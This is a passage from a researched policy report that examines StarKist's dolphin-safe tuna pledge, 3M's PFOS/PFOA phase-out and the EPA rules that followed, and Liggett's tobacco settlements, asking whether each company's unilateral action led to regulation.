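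To get the same result, a government would have had to control boats from nine countries, mostly on the high seas. American law did not apply to most of those boats, but the canners could refuse fish from any of them.

The canners could also check where their tuna came from, but only because of earlier regulation. Since 1988 American law had required an observer on every American tuna boat. By the late 1980s observers also sailed on 40% to 50% of foreign boats' trips, mostly through a programme the fishing nations ran together. The USDA economists note that the observers' reports gave canners a reliable way to choose tuna. Without them, the pledge would have depended on the word of captains who had reason to lie.

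### What the law did

The *Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act*, as Congress has since amended it, treats a false "dolphin safe" claim on a tuna product as a violation of section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the 1990 definition, tuna that large purse seiners caught in the eastern tropical Pacific qualified as dolphin safe only if an observer certified that the crew had not set a net on dolphins at any time during the trip. Tuna caught in high-seas driftnets, long nets that hang in the water and catch whatever swims into them, did not qualify.

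The Act did not ban encircling dolphins or selling unlabelled tuna caught that way. Representative Barbara Boxer, who had sponsored the labelling bill in the House, introduced another in January 1991 to ban the method for American boats and block imports of tuna caught with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Would Further Restrict Tuna Fishing* (1991). In 1992, when few American companies still wanted to handle tuna caught by encircling dolphins, Congress prohibited them from doing so.

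Shoppers cannot see or taste how a boat caught a fish, so a dishonest canner could have bought the cheaper tuna and still printed "dolphin safe" on the can. A legal definition protected the three companies from such competitors, which gave them a commercial reason to want one. This is a mild form of raising rivals' costs. *Politics of dolphin-safe tuna in the United States*, a study of the policy from 1984 to 2017, cites work by Körber showing that the label brought private gains to the American tuna industry.

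### Embargoes and Mexico's complaints

Import bans on tuna came from a different law, the Marine Mammal Protection Act. Amendments to it required the government to exclude tuna from countries whose fleets killed dolphins at more than twice the American rate in 1989, or more than one and a quarter times that rate in 1990. Earth Island sued to make the government enforce this, and *Environmental Group Wins Decision Enjoining Imports of Tuna by Mexico* (Zagaris, 1990) reported that the group's victory had led to threats of a trade war. The National Research Council dates the embargo on Mexico to October 1990, and others date it to February 1991, probably because the litigation continued.

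Ballance and colleagues connect the embargo to the labelling Act, but Earth Island won its case before that Act existed, so Mexico would have faced an embargo even if StarKist had done nothing.

Mexico complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed world trade. In 1991 a panel agreed that the embargo broke the rules, although the GATT's members never formally adopted the panel's decision. The panel accepted the label because it kept no goods out and applied equally to American and foreign tuna.

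In 2008 Mexico challenged the label itself at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the GATT's successor. Mexican boats fished mainly where the label's conditions were strict, while tuna from other oceans could carry the same label with far fewer checks. The WTO ruled against the United States in 2012. The United States tightened the rules for everyone else in 2013 and again in 2016, instead of loosening them for Mexico. *Dolphin-Safe Tuna Rules Just Got Tougher* (Hall, 2016) attributes the second change to the trade dispute and not to consumers. In 2017 the WTO authorised Mexico to impose sanctions worth $163 million a year, and in 2018 it found that the revised label complied with trade rules.

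### An attempt to loosen the definition

Mexico and other fishing nations also tried to change the label by negotiation. In the Panama Declaration of 1995, twelve countries, including the United States, agreed to strict limits on dolphin deaths. Several expected the United States to then lift its embargoes and let tuna be labeled dolphin safe if observers saw no dolphin die in that haul. In 1997 Congress allowed the embargoes to end but made the new definition depend on research into whether chasing and encircling dolphins harmed their populations.

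That condition mattered because counting bodies in the net may miss some deaths. Observers examined nursing females that had died in nets between 1973 and 1990, and 75% to 95% of them had no calf with them. If those calves died after losing their mothers, the true number of calf deaths was about 14% higher than recorded. Government scientists reported in 2002 that the two most depleted populations were not recovering at the expected rate, but they could not tell whether fishing or a change in the ocean was responsible.

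On 31 December 2002 the Secretary of Commerce nevertheless found no significant harm and loosened the definition. Environmental groups sued the same day. A federal court, which had rejected an earlier attempt in 2000, suspended the change and in 2004 ordered the government to keep the original definition. Accounts written between the change and the 2004 ruling, such as the USDA economists' account, describe the looser definition as the law, but it never took lasting effect.

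The largest canners had promised to keep the stricter standard whatever the government decided, so a looser legal definition would have let Mexican tuna carry the label without giving it many American buyers.

In lawsuits from 2019 onwards, shoppers alleged that the three brands don't live up to the label because their suppliers' nets and hooked lines still kill dolphins. The companies were still facing these claims in March 2021, as Ebersole (2021) reported in *How 'dolphin safe' is canned tuna, really?* In most fisheries, the main evidence for the label is a signed statement from the boat's captain, according to *Dolphin-Safe Tuna* by NOAA Fisheries, the agency that checks the label. Only large boats in the eastern tropical Pacific must always carry an observer.

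### Boats, dolphins and sales

Before the pledge, regulation, cheaper foreign competition and the canners' buying policies had already cut the American fleet in the eastern Pacific by more than two-thirds, from 124 boats in 1971 to 36 in 1985. By 1991 there were 11. The pledge ended what was left of the fishery. Eight boats then moved to the western Pacific, where tuna and dolphins rarely swim together, and by 1995 no American boat was setting nets on dolphins.

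Felando had predicted that foreign boats would sell their tuna elsewhere, and at first some did. In December 1990 an Earth Island campaigner told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that Italian canneries were buying up cheap tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins. The method is still common. Foreign boats used it 11,645 times in 2010, and it produced about 61% of the yellowfin that purse seiners caught in the eastern Pacific in 2018.

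Dolphin deaths fell anyway, from about 100,000 a year when StarKist made its pledge to 25,000 in 1991 and around 1,000 a year after 2000. American boats caused only about 12% of the deaths in 1989, so even if all of them had stopped at once, some 88,000 dolphins a year would still have died. Most of the improvement must have come from foreign crews encircling dolphins less often or releasing more of them.

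Much of that improvement came before 1992, when the international La Jolla Agreement set a limit on dolphin deaths for each boat and required it to stop encircling dolphins once it reached that limit. This gave every captain a personal reason to be careful, and Ballance and colleagues call the agreement a remarkable success. They also say that foreign fleets accepted it to get back into the American market. The canners' pledge, the label and the embargoes had all closed that market at about the same time, and the USDA economists think it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

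Critics of the pledge had a reasonable point about its side effects. Reason's *Sorry, Charley* (1990) quoted a fisheries consultant who said that boats leaving the eastern Pacific would catch younger tuna that had not yet bred. The consultant also said that the eastern Pacific's 11 million or so porpoises were not in danger, but that total was misleading. In 1993 scientists estimated that one population of spotted dolphins had fallen to 19% of its original size and one of spinner dolphins to 44%.

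Shoppers rewarded the canners only modestly. In *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?*, Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002) used monthly sales from 3,000 supermarkets between April 1988 and December 1995 to estimate how households divided their spending between canned tuna, other canned seafood, canned red meat and luncheon meat. They accounted for prices, advertising, news coverage and the gradual decline of tuna. LaBudde's film had reduced tuna's share, and the label slowly raised it to roughly one percentage point above what it would otherwise have been.

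Teisl and colleagues estimate that the label was worth between $6 million and $15 million a year to American households, depending on how they set up the model. That is 6 to 16 cents per household, enough to cover O'Reilly's extra two cents a can on three to eight cans. Nearly all brands adopted the label at once, so the researchers had no unlabelled tuna for comparison and could not separate the effect of the label from that of the pledge.

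### Did the pledge cause the law?

StarKist cannot have started the push for a law. Boxer's bill was already before Congress in October 1989, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on it on 3 April 1990, nine days before StarKist's announcement, according to the hearing record, *Marine Mammal Protection Act amendments* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1990). Joseph Biden was sponsoring a similar bill in the Senate.

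The change in the law's content is better evidence of StarKist's influence. Boxer's earlier proposal would have required canners to put a warning on tuna caught with nets that trap dolphins and a "Dolphin Safe" label on the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Dolphin Kill' Label Sought for Tuna Cans*. The final Act required no warning and instead regulated the "Dolphin Safe" claim that the three canners had just announced they would print. Once they had stopped buying tuna caught with those nets, very few cans would have needed a warning.

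The law's details also match the canners' own standard as the National Research Council described it. Both required an observer to certify the whole trip, and both exempted purse seiners of up to about 400 tons. But that description dates from 1992, after the law passed, so the companies may have copied the law. Earth Island, which says it created the label and persuaded Heinz to adopt it, could also have influenced both the law and the standard.

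Officials did not say they acted because StarKist had. Biden called StarKist "the most enlightened" canner on the day of its pledge, and Boxer told the Senate in 1997 that she and Biden had written the law and pushed for its passage. But Teisl and colleagues and the USDA economists both describe the Act as the government's response to the canners' new labels.

The pledge probably made the law easier to pass and milder for canners, though Congress might have passed some labelling law anyway, since the boycott was putting pressure on both companies and politicians. In October 1989 the industry was united against the bill, and the director of the U.S. Tuna Foundation told Congress that it would only help the boycott. After April 1990 the largest sellers had reason to want a legal definition of "dolphin safe", and only the boat owners were left to fight the bill. Their association had hired a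 public relations firm before the pledge, and the firm argued that American crews were much better at saving dolphins than foreign ones, according to the Holmes Report's *Dolphin Safe, Fishermen Endangered* (1991). This was largely true, but the canners no longer needed the American boats' fish.

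## 3M and PFOS: other producers fill the gap

StarKist's two main competitors copied its pledge within hours, but when 3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making the chemicals PFOS and PFOA, other companies took over part of the business. DuPont, one of 3M's customers, started making its own PFOA, and Chinese factories multiplied their output of PFOS.

### Chemicals that do not break down

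PFOS and PFOA belong to a large family of synthetic chemicals called PFAS, in which fluorine replaces hydrogen along a chain of carbon atoms. A molecule of PFOS, C₈F₁₇SO₃H, has eight carbon atoms surrounded by fluorine, with an acid group at one end. The fluorinated chain repels both water and oil, so manufacturers used these chemicals to keep stains out of carpets and grease out of paper packaging.

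*Highly Resolved Life Cycle Emissions of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (Song, Mei and colleagues, 2026) attributes the persistence of PFOS and PFOA to the same carbon chains, which carry fluorine along their whole length. According to EPA's *Perfluoroalkyl Sulfonates; Significant New Use Rule* (2002), water, microbes and sunlight don't break PFOS down once it is in the environment. Many of 3M's products contained larger molecules made from a raw material called POSF, and those molecules can decay into PFOS.

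The human body clears PFOS slowly. Charles Auer, the head of the EPA's chemical control division, reported an estimated half-life of four years in humans (Auer 2000, *Phaseout of PFOS*, an email to foreign regulators). At that rate, someone with no further exposure would still carry a quarter of the original amount after eight years.

### What 3M and the EPA knew

3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS builds up in blood, according to the *EPA PFAS Timeline* by EWG, a campaign group. The company had already started a large research programme. By May 2000 researchers had found PFOS at parts per million in the blood of 3M's factory workers and at parts per billion in samples from blood banks. They had also found it in fish-eating birds across the United States, in wildlife around the Baltic, and in undosed laboratory rats, where they traced it to fish meal in the feed.

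The most worrying experiment followed rats through two generations. At 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the researchers saw no harm. At 0.4 milligrams, many of the second-generation pups died, and at higher doses all of the first-generation pups died. 3M suggested that PFOS blocks a burst of cholesterol production just before birth, which would matter mainly in animals that bear litters. Auer thought this mechanism, if confirmed, would raise significant concerns for people too. The EPA's first calculations suggested that the exposures of workers, and possibly of the general public, were too close to harmful doses, but Auer warned that the calculations involved many assumptions.

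### The announcement of 16 May 2000

3M announced that it would stop making these chemicals worldwide, largely by the end of the year. The products brought in about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, or roughly $320 million. About 1,500 of its 71,000 employees had jobs connected with them. 3M expected a one-time charge of around $200 million, but in the same press release it forecast 2001 earnings somewhat above analysts' predictions.

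3M and the EPA explained the decision differently. 3M said that all existing knowledge showed no health risk at the levels found in people. Auer told foreign governments the same day that continued production was "an unacceptable technology that should be eliminated". 3M's *Legacy Chemistries and Aqueous Film Forming Foam* calls the phase-out proactive, while the EPA's statement said that it followed negotiations. The PFAS Project, which documents contaminated sites, cites pressure from regulators, residents and lawsuits near 3M's factories.

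3M probably didn't act because it feared quick regulation. Auer wrote that regulatory action would have been "difficult and time consuming at best". 3M told the EPA that other businesses were "more deserving of the company's energies and attention". The chemical brought in only 2% of 3M's sales and was found in everyone's blood, so giving it up cost the company fairly little, especially if it expected lawsuits.

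The EPA asked for a detailed plan and seems to have influenced it. The first version of 3M's *Phase-out Plan for POSF-Based Products* (2000), dated 16 June, would have let the company keep making paper and fabric treatments into the spring of 2001, and production that year could have reached 30% of the 2000 level. 3M met EPA staff on 20 June and sent a revised plan on 7 July, which it said reflected their comments and newer information. The revised plan set production at 12.3% of the 2000 level in 2001, 4.5% in 2002 and zero after that. Customers had to place their last orders by October 2000 and could buy no more than half of what they had bought in 1999.

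For the two extra years, 3M proposed to supply a product only if the chemical contributed substantially to a health, safety or environmental benefit, did an important job for which no acceptable substitute was ready, or was something a government agency specified or depended on. The June version of the proposal also included existing customer contracts as a criterion, but 3M dropped it in July. 3M also added related chemicals with six and ten carbon atoms to the phase-out.

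3M removed the names of its planned substitutes from the public copy of the plan. According to ITRC's technical guide *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*, 3M later used the same manufacturing process to make PFAS with four carbon atoms in place of the longer molecules it had given up.

### DuPont makes its own PFOA

3M sold PFOA mostly to companies that needed it to manufacture fluoropolymers, the group of plastics that includes Teflon. DuPont writes that it had bought PFOA from 3M for decades and began making its own in 2002 to keep supplying customers that had critical applications, because no replacement existed. It also says it did not believe PFOA harmed anyone's health.

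DuPont's *Biennial Report for the Manufacture of APFO*, sent to the EPA, confirms that its plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina, started producing APFO, the ammonium salt of PFOA, in late 2002. DuPont blacked out the quantities, so outsiders cannot tell how much of 3M's output it replaced. Since DuPont was producing for its own use and had no substitute, it probably replaced most of what it used to buy. The journalist Greg Barnes reports that DuPont bought the production rights from 3M, which would mean 3M earned money from its own replacement. DuPont's account does not mention such a purchase.

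Exposure to PFOA returned along with production. The average PFOA level in the blood of exposed Fayetteville workers was 0.011 parts per million in 2002, when the plant had barely started, and 0.217 in 2003. DuPont tested 17 samples in the first year and 44 in the second, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise by itself. Early in 2003, DuPont also found PFOA in groundwater at the site, which it blamed on an older leak from another part of the works. Two new wells where it expected fallout from the PFOA plant showed no measurable amount.

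Other producers continued as well. The EPA noted in May 2000 that other American companies also made PFOA. According to a 2015 OECD assessment cited by ITRC, growing production in China, India and Russia might have offset the later American phase-out.

### PFOS moves to China

In early 2000, 3M made 80% to 90% of the world's POSF, according to ITRC. 3M forecast that it would make 8.1 million pounds that year, or about 3,700 tonnes. If that was 80% to 90% of the total, all other producers together made between 400 and 900 tonnes.

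Chinese companies made about 30 tonnes of PFOS in 2001, and published estimates for 2008 reach 250 tonnes. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Industrial source identification and emission estimation of perfluorooctane sulfonate in China*, date the steep rise from 2003 and attribute it to domestic and foreign demand. Song and colleagues also write that Chinese output surged after 3M left. They estimate that China's PFOS emissions grew from about 8 tonnes in 2000 to 156 in 2009, mostly from industrial use, especially metal plating, though the plausible range for 2009 is 21 to 569 tonnes.

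The increase was large for China but small next to the output 3M gave up. Even 250 tonnes is only about 7% of 3M's output in 2000. Song and colleagues put China's entire production of PFOS from 1985 to 2023 at 3,601 tonnes, about as much as 3M's output of POSF in a single year. The World Bank's *Reduction and Phase-out of PFOS in Priority Sectors Project* (2017) gives a much lower total of 1,600 tonnes up to 2017. Weights of PFOS and POSF are not exactly comparable, because companies turn POSF into PFOS and other products, but no reasonable conversion would close the gap between China's output and 3M's.

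Not all of the Chinese growth replaced 3M's output, either. By Song and colleagues' figures, China exported less than a sixth of the PFOS it made. Most of the PFOS went to Chinese platers, textile finishers and others whose industries were expanding anyway, though some of them might have bought from 3M if it had stayed. Replacement by rivals therefore cancelled only a small part of the benefit of 3M's withdrawal. German and Italian producers also continued for years. In 2015 four companies in China were still producing a little over 100 tonnes of the raw material a year, and by early 2017 China was the only country known to be making PFOS.

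Antarctic snow provides an independent record of PFOA. *Increasing Accumulation of Perfluorocarboxylate Contaminants Revealed in an Antarctic Firn Core* reports that the amount of PFOA settling there rose sharply between 1997 and 2000 and fell between 2000 and 2003, as one would expect if 3M's exit mattered. Deposits of PFBA, a related chemical with only four carbon atoms, then rose rapidly. *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Environment* links higher PFBA levels in water and air to the industry's switch to shorter molecules.

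### The rules and whom they bound

| Year | Measure | Content | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Two EPA significant new use rules | 90 days' notice before making or importing any of 88 chemicals related to PFOS | Every maker and importer in the United States |
| 2006 | PFOA Stewardship Program | Cut PFOA emissions and product content by 95% by 2010; eliminate them by 2015 | Nobody; eight companies volunteered |
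| 2009 | Stockholm Convention listing of PFOS | Restricts production and use, with exceptions | Countries that accepted the amendment, which the United States has not |
| 2019 | Stockholm Convention listing of PFOA | Ends production and use, with exceptions | Countries that accepted the amendment |
| 2020 | EPA significant new use rule | Restricts imports of products containing certain PFAS that companies had phased out | Importers into the United States |

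The 2002 rules relied on a provision of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, that lets the EPA declare a use of a chemical to be a "significant new use". Anyone who wants to start that use must then notify the agency 90 days ahead, and the agency can limit or prohibit it. The EPA cannot apply the provision to ongoing uses.

3M was the only American maker of PFOS, so once it stopped, production by anyone else would count as a new use. The EPA proposed the rule on 18 October 2000, five months after 3M's announcement, and counted new uses from that date. Otherwise a competitor could have started production before the rule became final and claimed the use already existed.

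EPA issued its first final rule in March 2002, covering 13 chemicals, and a second that December, covering the remaining 75. The same day it published the first rule, it proposed exempting small, controlled uses in semiconductors, aircraft hydraulics and photographic imaging, for which no substitute worked. The rules were not an outright ban, but in 2012 no company reported making or importing PFOS above the 25,000-pound reporting threshold.

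The EPA could not do the same for PFOA while DuPont and others were making it. In January 2006 it invited companies to join its voluntary stewardship programme. Eight did, including DuPont and 3M's subsidiary Dyneon, and the EPA says all eight met the goals. The programme did not restrict other companies or imported goods, a gap that the 2020 rule partly closed. According to ITRC, the EPA said the rule "levels the playing field" for companies that had already given up the chemicals, so the volunteers had faced foreign competition for about five years after finishing their phase-out.

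The Stockholm listing affected most of the producers that had expanded after 3M left. It took effect for China only in March 2014, nearly fourteen years after 3M's announcement. OECD's *People's Republic of China* records that China restricted production in 2011 and banned most uses in 2014. Song and colleagues date China's full ban to the end of 2023. In 2017 the World Bank approved a $67 million project to help Chinese companies close or convert production lines, with China to pay about $43 million. PFOS was hard to phase out in metal plating because platers used it to suppress a mist that exposes workers to toxic chromium.

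Estimates of China's PFOS emissions after the restrictions differ widely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China's air, water and soil*, estimate that PFOS emissions fell from 49 tonnes in 2016 to 5.2 in 2021, and PFOA emissions from 75 tonnes to 0.31. Song and colleagues estimate that PFOS emissions were still 70 tonnes in 2023. Their estimate includes releases from waste and from products already in use, such as carpets and coatings, while Ouyang and colleagues left out household sources. Both teams agree that emissions fell after the restrictions, but neither isolates how much of the fall the restrictions caused.

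### Did 3M's exit cause the rules?

The evidence is stronger for the American rules on PFOS than for any of the earlier cases. 3M acted before the EPA had proposed anything, although the agency was already negotiating with the company and said on the day of the announcement that it was considering regulation. By July, 3M expected a proposal within weeks and asked the EPA to let it and its customers add more uses in 2001 and 2002, possibly under a cap on total production.

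3M's decision determined which chemicals the rules covered. The EPA listed only chemicals that 3M had publicly discontinued, and left out others on its inventory because nobody had withdrawn them. It removed two chemicals that it had included in the proposal by mistake after 3M pointed out that its phase-out plan did not cover them.

EPA's *Response to Questions about Risk Management Activities on PFOS* (2002), a letter to the OECD signed by Auer, also states directly that the rules extended the phase-out "from a voluntary unilateral action by 3M to the entire U.S. market". Auer was explaining his agency's own work to other governments and had no obvious reason to flatter 3M.

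Without 3M's exit, the EPA could not have used this provision, and Auer expected any other regulation to be slow. The history of PFOA suggests what might have happened otherwise. 3M gave up PFOS and PFOA on the same day, but PFOA had other American producers, and for years the EPA had to rely on companies to act voluntarily. The comparison is imperfect because Auer thought PFOA posed a different kind of risk. Still, it suggests that a company's unilateral exit leads to a rule most easily when no domestic competitor is left to object.

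The link to the Stockholm listing is weaker. On the day of 3M's announcement, Auer wrote to officials in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia that he would ask the OECD for a discussion. By June 2002 the OECD had an assessment of PFOS and was asking governments what they planned to do. The announcement helped put PFOS on the international agenda. But the treaty lists chemicals because they persist, accumulate, travel long distances and cause harm, and PFOS met those criteria whoever made it. Governments would probably have listed it eventually, though perhaps later if its main producer had still been defending it.

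### Credit, penalties and lawsuits

EPA administrator Carol Browner said in 2000 that 3M deserved "great credit for identifying this problem and coming forward voluntarily". But in 2006 the company paid the EPA about $1.5 million to settle 244 alleged violations of chemical reporting rules, which it had disclosed after an audit. Some of them concerned its PFAS. DuPont had paid $10.25 million the year before for failing to report the risks of PFOA, according to EWG.

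3M has since paid billions of dollars in settlements over PFAS pollution, and a large group of personal injury claims was still awaiting trial in January 2026, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026). These costs come from decades of production, and the decision to stop kept them from growing. They also make the phase-out look like less of a sacrifice, because a company that could foresee even part of them had a strong selfish reason to quit. Still, DuPont could see much of the same evidence about PFOA and built a plant. Whatever its motive, 3M's decision had real effects, and most of what the EPA knew came from 3M's data.

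### The end of PFAS manufacture at 3M

3M kept making other PFAS after 2002, and in recent years it sold more than $1.2 billion worth of products containing them annually. In December 2022 it announced that it would stop making all PFAS, and it did so by the end of 2025. The exit eliminated 1,200 jobs. ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, credits 3M with starting a trend, since the German company BASF plans to leave PFAS by 2028 (*3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025*, 2026).

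3M also said in 2022 that it would work to end its use of PFAS, but that has gone more slowly. ChemSec counts almost 7,000 products from which 3M has removed PFAS, mainly abrasives and tapes, and about 14,000 that still contain them, including lithium-ion batteries, circuit boards, seals and gaskets. The PFAS in these products now come from 3M's suppliers. 3M says regulatory or industry standards require some of these uses, so it could not end them until the standards changed.

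## Liggett: a small firm breaks a united industry

3M was the only American maker of PFOS, so it could end production in the United States by itself. Liggett sold about 2% of American cigarettes, and if it had closed its factory, smokers would have bought other brands. It kept selling cigarettes, but it gave up its place in the industry's common defence against lawsuits and disclosed secrets that its competitors wanted to keep.

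### Forty years without paying

Until 1996 no American cigarette maker had agreed to pay anything in response to claims that smoking kills. Dahiya and Yermack (1999), in *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy*, explain that the companies avoided paying by fighting every claim whatever the cost. The smokers' lawyers, who earned nothing unless they won, usually ran out of money first. The companies also pointed to the federal health warning carried on every pack since 1966 and argued that smokers had accepted the risk.

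Neither tactic worked as well against a state government, which could afford a long lawsuit and couldn't be blamed for choosing to smoke. In May 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette makers for what it had spent treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It argued that the companies had profited unjustly while taxpayers paid the medical bills. Florida passed a law that removed some of the companies' usual defences and let the state divide any damages among them by market share. By March 1997, 22 states had sued.

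Meanwhile, the industry's secrets had become dangerous to the companies. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed smokers to sue over risks that the companies had concealed. In April 1994 the heads of the cigarette companies, including Liggett's, swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Later that year, papers that a paralegal had taken from Brown & Williamson, the third-largest producer, became public. They showed that the company had known nicotine was addictive.

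### The company with the least to lose

The investor Bennett LeBow had bought Liggett in 1986, mostly with borrowed money, and controlled it through a holding company, Brooke Group. In 1995 Brooke Group had $407 million of long-term debt, and its shares were worth $160 million. By the end of 1997 its liabilities exceeded its assets by $488 million, according to Vector Group, as Brooke Group was later renamed. LeBow told PBS that Liggett could not afford to lose even one state's case: "We go immediately bankrupt." Philip Morris, the market leader, was already paying part of Liggett's legal fees, and LeBow did not want to become its "satellite".

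The industry's strategy of denying everything worked only if every company kept to it, because they all held similar documents. Liggett gained almost nothing from keeping to it. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) puts its 1997 operating profit at $20 million, out of $7.9 billion for the industry. LeBow owned 56.5% of Brooke Group's shares, so he would collect more than half of the gain if a risky move succeeded, while the company's lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed. Dahiya and Yermack find it puzzling that the other companies did not anticipate Liggett's defection and buy him out.

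More immediately, LeBow was trying in March 1996 to take control of RJR Nabisco, the second-largest cigarette maker, and separate its food business from its tobacco business so that smokers' lawsuits could not reach the food company's assets. He wrote his first settlement so that a company merging with Liggett could share its terms, unless that company had more than 30% of the market. RJR Nabisco had just under 30%. Brooke Group told RJR Nabisco's shareholders that the settlement would cost their company little more than a penny a pack, but in April they voted to keep the existing management.

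### What Liggett agreed to

Liggett settled with five states on 15 March 1996 and with 22 on 20 March 1997.

| | March 1996 | March 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $5 million over ten years, plus 2.5% to 7.5% of pretax income until the 25th year | 25% of pretax income for 25 years, plus $25 million if Liggett merged with another tobacco company |
| Health effects | No admission | Public statement that smoking causes lung cancer and that nicotine is addictive |
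| Warning | None added | "Smoking is Addictive" on packs and advertisements |
| Documents | No legal privileges waived | Liggett's own confidential papers, and help in obtaining the industry's |
| Marketing | No cartoons; some of the limits the FDA had proposed | Similar limits, plus support for the FDA's rule |

Liggett's settlements involved little money. When Liggett first settled, the Associated Press estimated in the Los Angeles Times' *Deal Is Seen as the First Crack in Industry Solidarity* that the states and a separate group of smokers would receive about $1.3 million a year. The second settlement took a much larger share of Liggett's profits, a quarter, but Liggett had lost $14.6 million before tax in 1996, according to Frontline's *1996*, a page by the PBS series, so a quarter of that year's profits would have been nothing. Dahiya and Yermack describe the $25 million as an upfront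 payment, but under the *Attorneys General Settlement Agreement* (1997) it fell due only after a merger.

Liggett's marketing limits also cost it little. Under the first *Settlement Agreement* (1996), Liggett could limit its compliance to keep the net cost below $1 million a year. It could also withdraw if the other companies won in court. "This settlement gives Brooke the best of both worlds," LeBow said in a press release attached to Brooke Group's *Schedule 13D/A* (1996).

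A year later the states wanted evidence, and LeBow gave it to them. His public statement acknowledged what "the Surgeon General and respected medical researchers" had found about cancer, heart disease and emphysema. The statement was news only because a cigarette maker had signed it. The same day, his competitors pointed out that he had testified in 1993 that he did not believe tobacco was addictive. The settlement barred anyone from using it in court as an admission of liability by Liggett.

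Lawyers' advice to a client is normally confidential, and for decades the companies had used this privilege to keep research and marketing papers out of court. Liggett waived it for its own documents and promised that its employees would testify. It could not waive the privilege for papers it shared with its competitors, such as the notes of the Committee of Counsel, a group of company lawyers who coordinated the industry's strategy, so it sent these to the courts under seal for judges to decide what to release. The New York Times (1997) reported that the other four companies obtained a North Carolina judge's order restricting disclosure that same day.

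Liggett barely fits the definition of self-restraint. It accepted some limits on its marketing before any law required them, but it remained free to make and sell cigarettes, and the losses fell mainly on other companies. In the three days around the second settlement, Brooke Group's shares rose 20% relative to the stock market, a gain of $16 million. Shares of Philip Morris, RJR Nabisco and Loews, the owner of Lorillard, fell by an average of 6%, a loss of about $12 billion. Some of that fall may have had other causes, because the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* reported that legal news had hurt tobacco shares three times that week.

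### The national deal that failed

Within two weeks of Liggett's first settlement, RJR Nabisco's chief executive, Steven Goldstone, said for the first time that he would be interested in resolving the legal and political fight over cigarettes. On 16 April 1997, less than a month after the second settlement, the Wall Street Journal reported that the major companies were negotiating with the states. On 20 June they announced a deal in which the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept limits on their marketing. In return, the law would ban class actions (lawsuits on behalf of large groups of smokers) and cap what individual smokers could win each year.

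Only Congress could grant that protection. The companies also needed its help with antitrust law, because the deal had them raising prices together and made it hard for new producers to enter the market. Members of Congress then began to rewrite the deal. Senator John McCain's bill raised the payments to $516 billion and tightened the marketing limits. It also imposed a charge of $1.10 a pack and exempted companies with less than 3% of the market, including Liggett. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that this exemption would give Liggett more than $400 million a year in pretax profit, when investors valued the whole company at about $100 million.

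RJR Nabisco abandoned the deal in April 1998 and the others followed. They ran ads attacking the bill as a huge tax increase, and the Senate dropped it in June. But the states' lawsuits continued, and in May the companies had settled with Minnesota alone for $6.5 billion.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

In November 1998 the companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years to settle with the 46 states that had not already made their own deals. The *Master Settlement Agreement* banned cartoons in their advertising, billboards, advertisements on public transport and the sale of clothing with cigarette brand names. The companies had to shut down the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying organisation, and open many internal documents to the public. They did not get the protection from class actions and individual lawsuits that they had wanted in 1997.

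The deal was vulnerable because the companies that signed it would raise their prices to cover the payments, and small producers that had not signed could then undercut them. These small producers had about 0.1% of the market when the 1997 deal was announced and an estimated 1.1% in 1998.

The negotiators attached a model law for each state to pass. Under it, a cigarette maker must either join the settlement and pay, or deposit a fixed amount in escrow for every cigarette it sells. The deposit started at about 19 cents a pack and rose to about 38 cents from 2007, before adjusting for inflation. The money stays there for 25 years to cover any lawsuit the state wins against the company, and the company then gets back whatever is left. States had a strong reason to pass and enforce the law. If the signatories lost enough market share to outsiders because of the settlement, they could reduce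 their payments to states that had not done so.

Liggett was a harder problem because its earlier settlements gave it lasting rights to looser marketing limits and lower payments than its competitors, and it could share these advantages with a merger partner. The states' attorneys general refused to sign while Liggett could undercut everyone else. Philip Morris therefore paid Brooke Group $300 million for three minor brands, L&M, Chesterfield and Lark, and LeBow gave up his special position. The brands had combined sales of $60 million a year, so most of the price was for his consent.

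Liggett also received an exemption. Unlike the original signatories, a company that joined the settlement later paid only on sales above the greater of its 1998 market share and 125% of its 1997 share. Liggett's threshold was 1.67% of the market.

To see what Liggett's exemption was worth, suppose Americans buy 23.9 billion packs a year, as they did in 1997, and the payments cost a large company 40 cents a pack. Liggett can sell 1.67% of the total, or about 399 million packs, without paying anything. A large company would owe about $160 million on the same sales. If Liggett's share grew to 2%, or 478 million packs, it would owe 40 cents on only the extra 79 million, or about $32 million. That averages less than 7 cents a pack across all its sales.

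In 1997 Liggett earned an operating profit of 6 cents a pack. If it raised its prices as much as its competitors did, the exemption would bring in several times that much per pack. Dahiya and Yermack cite an estimate of $100 million a year, about what one would expect from the number of packs Liggett had left to sell after parting with the three brands.

### Who gained and who paid

Dahiya and Yermack measured the effect on shareholders by comparing each company's shares with the S&P 500 index. A dollar invested in Brooke Group in August 1995 had grown to $4.35 by the end of September 1999. The same dollar would have grown to $2.28 in the index, $1.71 in Philip Morris, $1.28 in RJR and $1.22 in Loews.

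The study concludes that LeBow's strategy made his own shareholders rich and contributed to "massive destruction of wealth" in the rest of the industry. The claim about his shareholders is well supported, although their gains were tiny beside the other companies' losses. The claim about the rest of the industry is less certain. Between March 1997 and November 1998 the other three companies lost about $7.6 billion relative to the index, but by the study's own statistical test, a loss of that size could easily have been chance. Their shares rose slightly when they announced the final settlement.

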